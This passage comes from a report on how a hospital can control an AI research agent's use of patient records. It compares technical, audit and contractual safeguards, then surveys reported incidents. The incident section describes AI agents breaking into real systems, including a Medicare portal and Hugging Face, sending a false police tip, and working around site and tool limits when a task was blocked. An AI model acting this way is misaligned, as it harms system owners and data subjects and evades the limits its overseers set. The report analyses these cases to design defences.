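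The hospital's best response is to deny the institute physical access to the machine. Intel (2025) advises anyone who relies on an attestation to check how well the machine is physically protected, and adds that owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. The hospital could release its key only to machines that a large cloud company certifies as its own, and the institute would rent one of these without ever handling it. The hospital would then have to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, who have less reason than the institute to want the records.

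### Moving the analysis to the records

The hospital can avoid the problem by keeping the records, running the institute's program on its own servers, and releasing only approved results. Martella, Martella and Longo (2025), in *Designing Data Spaces*, describe such remote processing as itself a form of usage control, since outsiders have less direct contact with the data. The hospital has to supply computing power and staff time, and somebody has to check that a "summary" doesn't contain hidden copies of records. An institute that uses data from ten hospitals has to make ten such arrangements.

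Federated learning reduces that work when several hospitals want to train one model. A coordinator sends each hospital the same starting model. Each trains it on its own records and returns the new weights, and the coordinator averages them according to the number of patients. Take the earlier toy model, whose single weight predicts a patient's stay in days. If a hospital with 3,000 patients returns 8 and one with 1,000 patients returns 12, the new weight is:

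```text
(3,000 × 8 + 1,000 × 12) / 4,000 = 9
```

The coordinator then sends out the new model and the process repeats. The records stay where they are, but the returned weights can reveal them. If a hospital starts with a weight of 0, moves it halfway towards the length of one patient's stay and returns 5, the coordinator can work out that the patient stayed 10 days. Averaging over many patients makes this harder but not impossible, and the finished model can still memorise records like any other model.

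Secure multiparty computation hides even these intermediate values. Suppose hospital A had 120 readmissions and hospital B had 85, and they want to know only the total. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares, which add up to the number if one keeps only the last three digits of the sum:

```text
                      server 1    server 2    server 3
Hospital A (120)         417         902         801
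Hospital B  (85)         633         208         244
Last three digits
of each column sum       050         110         045

Total: 50 + 110 + 45 = 205
```

Each server sees one share from each hospital, which reveals nothing on its own. If the three servers pool their shares, they can reconstruct both numbers, so the method assumes that they don't collude. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (Fabianek, Krenn and colleagues, 2024) identifies this assumption as the main difficulty in deploying the method, and proposes that data spaces certify the servers and let participants choose among them. Hospital A can also learn that hospital B had 85 by subtracting its own 120 from the total of 205.

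Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which calculates on encrypted numbers without being able to read them. It requires less communication than multiparty computation but more calculation. Both methods can in principle carry out any computation, and neither requires trust in a chip maker, which Fabianek and colleagues consider important for patient data. Both are still impractical for language models. Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At 200 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take more than five hours.

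| Method | Whom the hospital must trust | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved program on trusted hardware | Chip maker and whoever has physical access | Inspecting the program | Answers; everything, if someone steals the attestation key |
| Institute's program on the hospital's servers | Its own staff | Computing power and checking results | Approved results |
| Federated learning | Coordinator, unless it sees only encrypted updates | Training at every site | Returned weights and the finished model |
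| Secure multiparty computation | Servers not to collude | Communication and specialist knowledge | The result |

Running the institute's program on the hospital's servers seems the best choice for a study of one hospital's records. Trusted hardware in a third party's data centre is more practical for an agent that has to combine records from many hospitals. Multiparty computation suits a few fixed statistics, such as total readmissions.

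### Certification, audit and liability

None of the methods in the table can show why an analyst asked a question or what they later do with the answer. For that, the hospital needs people who can inspect the institute and a contract that makes a breach expensive.

A certificate is useful only if the hospital checks what it doesn't cover. In the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), Ernst & Young judged Apple's controls for checking and certifying new servers effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The auditors gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI services and did not examine the three outside companies that provide physical security at some data centres. Since the attacks of 2025 require physical access, a hospital that relied on such a certificate would need separate evidence about physical security at those data centres.

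An auditor of the institute should likewise check what attestation does not cover: who can enter the server room, whether staff retype records from the screen, and what happens to results after they leave the approved program. The hospital can help by fingerprinting the data, which means marking each recipient's copy differently, as with the codes planted in training data. Recipients who compare several copies can often damage the marks. Biddle and colleagues preferred fingerprinting to watermarks that every device must detect, but they expected the evidence to be hard to use in court because detection is statistical and can produce false positives.

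Penalties have to make up for the breaches that nobody finds. Suppose the institute could earn €100,000 by selling an analysis to a drug company and has a 5% chance of getting caught. The penalty must exceed €2 million before the expected loss outweighs the gain:

```text
0.05 × €2,000,000 = €100,000
```

A small institute may not have €2 million, so a penalty of that size may not deter it. The hospital could require insurance, or raise the chance of detection with more audits. If the chance of detection were 50%, a penalty just above €200,000 would be enough.

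The contract can also make some hidden breaches visible. The hospital could require a fresh attestation every day and treat a missing one as a breach, whatever the reason. It could also hold the institute liable for everything its agents do with the records, even when a model makes a mistake or follows an instruction hidden in a patient's note. The institute would then have a financial reason to use the strictest gateway it can work with, even where the hospital can't check.

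## Incidents in which AI systems used data or access beyond what was allowed

A contract that makes the institute liable for its agents helps the hospital only if somebody notices a breach. Companies, customers and governments have reported cases in which an AI system accessed, used or kept data in violation of a rule or promise. The table groups six of these cases by cause.

| Cause | Case | Rule or promise | Where it should have taken effect |
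|---|---|---|---|
| Missing enforcement point | Claude in security tests, 2026 | Attack only simulated targets | The test environment's network |
| Missing enforcement point | False tip to Philadelphia police, 2026 | Don't send the police invented tips | Anthropic's software, before the form went out |
| Faulty enforcement point | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Don't process emails labelled confidential | Microsoft's policy check |
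| Model worked around a restriction | Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Outsiders see only published data | The portal's server |
| Model worked around a restriction | Claude on other organisations' websites, 2026 | Limits set by the sites and by Claude's own tools | The sites and the tools |
| Law overrode a promise | ChatGPT logs, 2025 | Delete within 30 days | OpenAI's storage |

### Nothing between the model and the outside world

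Developers give a model targets in a closed simulation to test whether it can attack computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. The tests therefore relied on a statement in the prompt instead of a closed network. That statement may also have done harm, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated ones.

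Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came across a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

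Anthropic notified the affected organisations and added the missing control. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspect ones. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is an enforcement point where Lee and Lee recommend one, but it can miss cases that a closed network would stop.

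According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This involved no break-in, since a tip form has to accept messages from strangers. The check therefore belonged on Anthropic's side, where a tool gateway could have let the model read pages but not submit forms. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the tip.

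### A label that Copilot ignored

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search and summarise a user's emails and documents. An organisation can set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential". *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a test in which the rule worked as intended. A user sent a labelled email about a fictitious project, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Even when the rule works, a user can therefore learn that such an email exists.

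In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts, despite a data loss prevention (DLP) rule meant to stop it. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the failure to a code error. The inbox was unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that a sent email can include the incoming messages it answers.

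Customers were the first to report the fault, on 21 January. Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February, according to *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails*. The fault may have existed before anyone reported it.

The organisations had set a usage rule that let an employee read an email but did not let Copilot process it. Copilot broke that rule even if no email reached a new reader. Microsoft's defence, as Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports it, was that nobody saw data they weren't already authorised to see, which addresses access control but not the usage rule.

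The customers had written the policy correctly and switched it on, but they could not inspect the software that enforced it. They could still test it from outside, for example by placing a labelled email about an invented project in every folder and having a program ask Copilot about each email every day. A test that covered only the inbox would have missed this fault.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in Australia's parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved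 both public and non-public data.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

The same agent encountered two enforcement points that night, and only one failed. The case is therefore evidence for sound access control as well as about the agent. OpenAI's own controls contributed little, since the agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models and nobody at OpenAI stopped it.

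| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
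| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have heard | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of old records that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It wrote to the agency at least 29 days later, and the message went unread for another day and a half. In a data-sharing contract, the hospital could set a deadline for reporting breaches and name a person who must receive the report, but neither term would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's security team documented the breach.

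Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". According to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026), the government ordered a forensic investigation. It also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

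### Ordinary tasks, unwelcome persistence

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four categories of less serious behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and exceeded the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

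The tasks were harmless. A Korean summary of the report, posted on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't finish a task as set and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent at the research institute could do the same without any hidden instruction in a patient's record. If the hospital's gateway refused it a field the analysis needed, it might look for the same information elsewhere.

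Anthropic thinks that tasks that clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures. But it expects users to give agents vague tasks every day, so it combines training with classifiers and other controls. The experiments on written rules suggest the same combination.

Anthropic's immediate response was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This works without anyone having to predict what a model will try next, but it also rules out tests on live websites. The suspension applies to evaluations, whereas the report also covers Anthropic's everyday use of Claude.

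### A court order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI promises to delete a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless it has to keep the conversation for legal or security reasons. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement when, on 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order covered even temporary chats, as Willison (2025) points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

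OpenAI explained the order to users on 5 June in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), so there was no hidden breach to detect. It also challenged the order in court. The court refused to reconsider, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, and the two sides later negotiated an end to the order.

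The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 9 October, settled this dispute. It ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 could still be stored in October. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named. In an update on 22 October, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

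Software that enforced deletion, by erasing the logs on day 30 or destroying their encryption key, would have put OpenAI in breach of the order. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for "zero data retention", because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the model's answers. If the institute's agent uses an outside company's model, the hospital should therefore insist on such a contract instead of accepting a promise to delete later. It should also require the institute to report any legal order that prevents deletion.

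### Evidence that sat in the logs

In another case, OpenAI reacted faster but still too late to prevent harm. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, and the company learned of this only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI says it has since improved that monitoring.

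Both developers could find breaches months later because they had kept records of what their agents did. In the terms of *Distributed Usage Control*, the breaches were observable, but only by the developers. Even with a contract, Services Australia therefore could not have claimed compensation until OpenAI told it what had happened.

Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with rules on deletion. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, and if the company had deleted its agents' logs after 30 days, the review might have found nothing. The hospital wants the institute to delete patient data quickly but also wants to be able to investigate in the spring what an agent did in January. It could ask the institute to keep a record of every tool call that includes the time, tool, destination and record identifiers but not the contents. That record would still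 be sensitive, though much less so than the charts.

### Why the cases give no rate

Anthropic's searches come closest to a count, and they show how much depends on the denominator:

```text
3 incidents in     141,000 transcripts   →  1 in  47,000
4 incidents in 481,000,000 transcripts   →  1 in 120,000,000
```

The second figure is about 2,500 times lower than the first, although it includes one more incident. Most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to reach an outside system. Neither figure measures how often an agent breaks a rule when it has the opportunity and a reason, which the hospital would need to know.

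The known cases are also unrepresentative. The Medicare agent and the models in Anthropic's security tests ran without the safeguards of released products, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents do the same. A company that searches its logs and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither.

Most of the details come from the companies involved, which also judge how serious the incidents were. Anthropic calls the impact of the October cases minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders have supplied some details. Philadelphia's police spoke publicly about the false tip, Copilot's customers reported the fault, and a senator's request led to the disclosure of the Medicare emails. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own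 report on an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

None of these cases involves a data consumer that secretly broke an agreement with a provider. If the institute kept a copy of the patient records after 31 January, outsiders would see no sign of it, such as an attack on a foreign server or a strange summary shown to a customer. Only the institute would have the evidence, and it would have no reason to publish a report.
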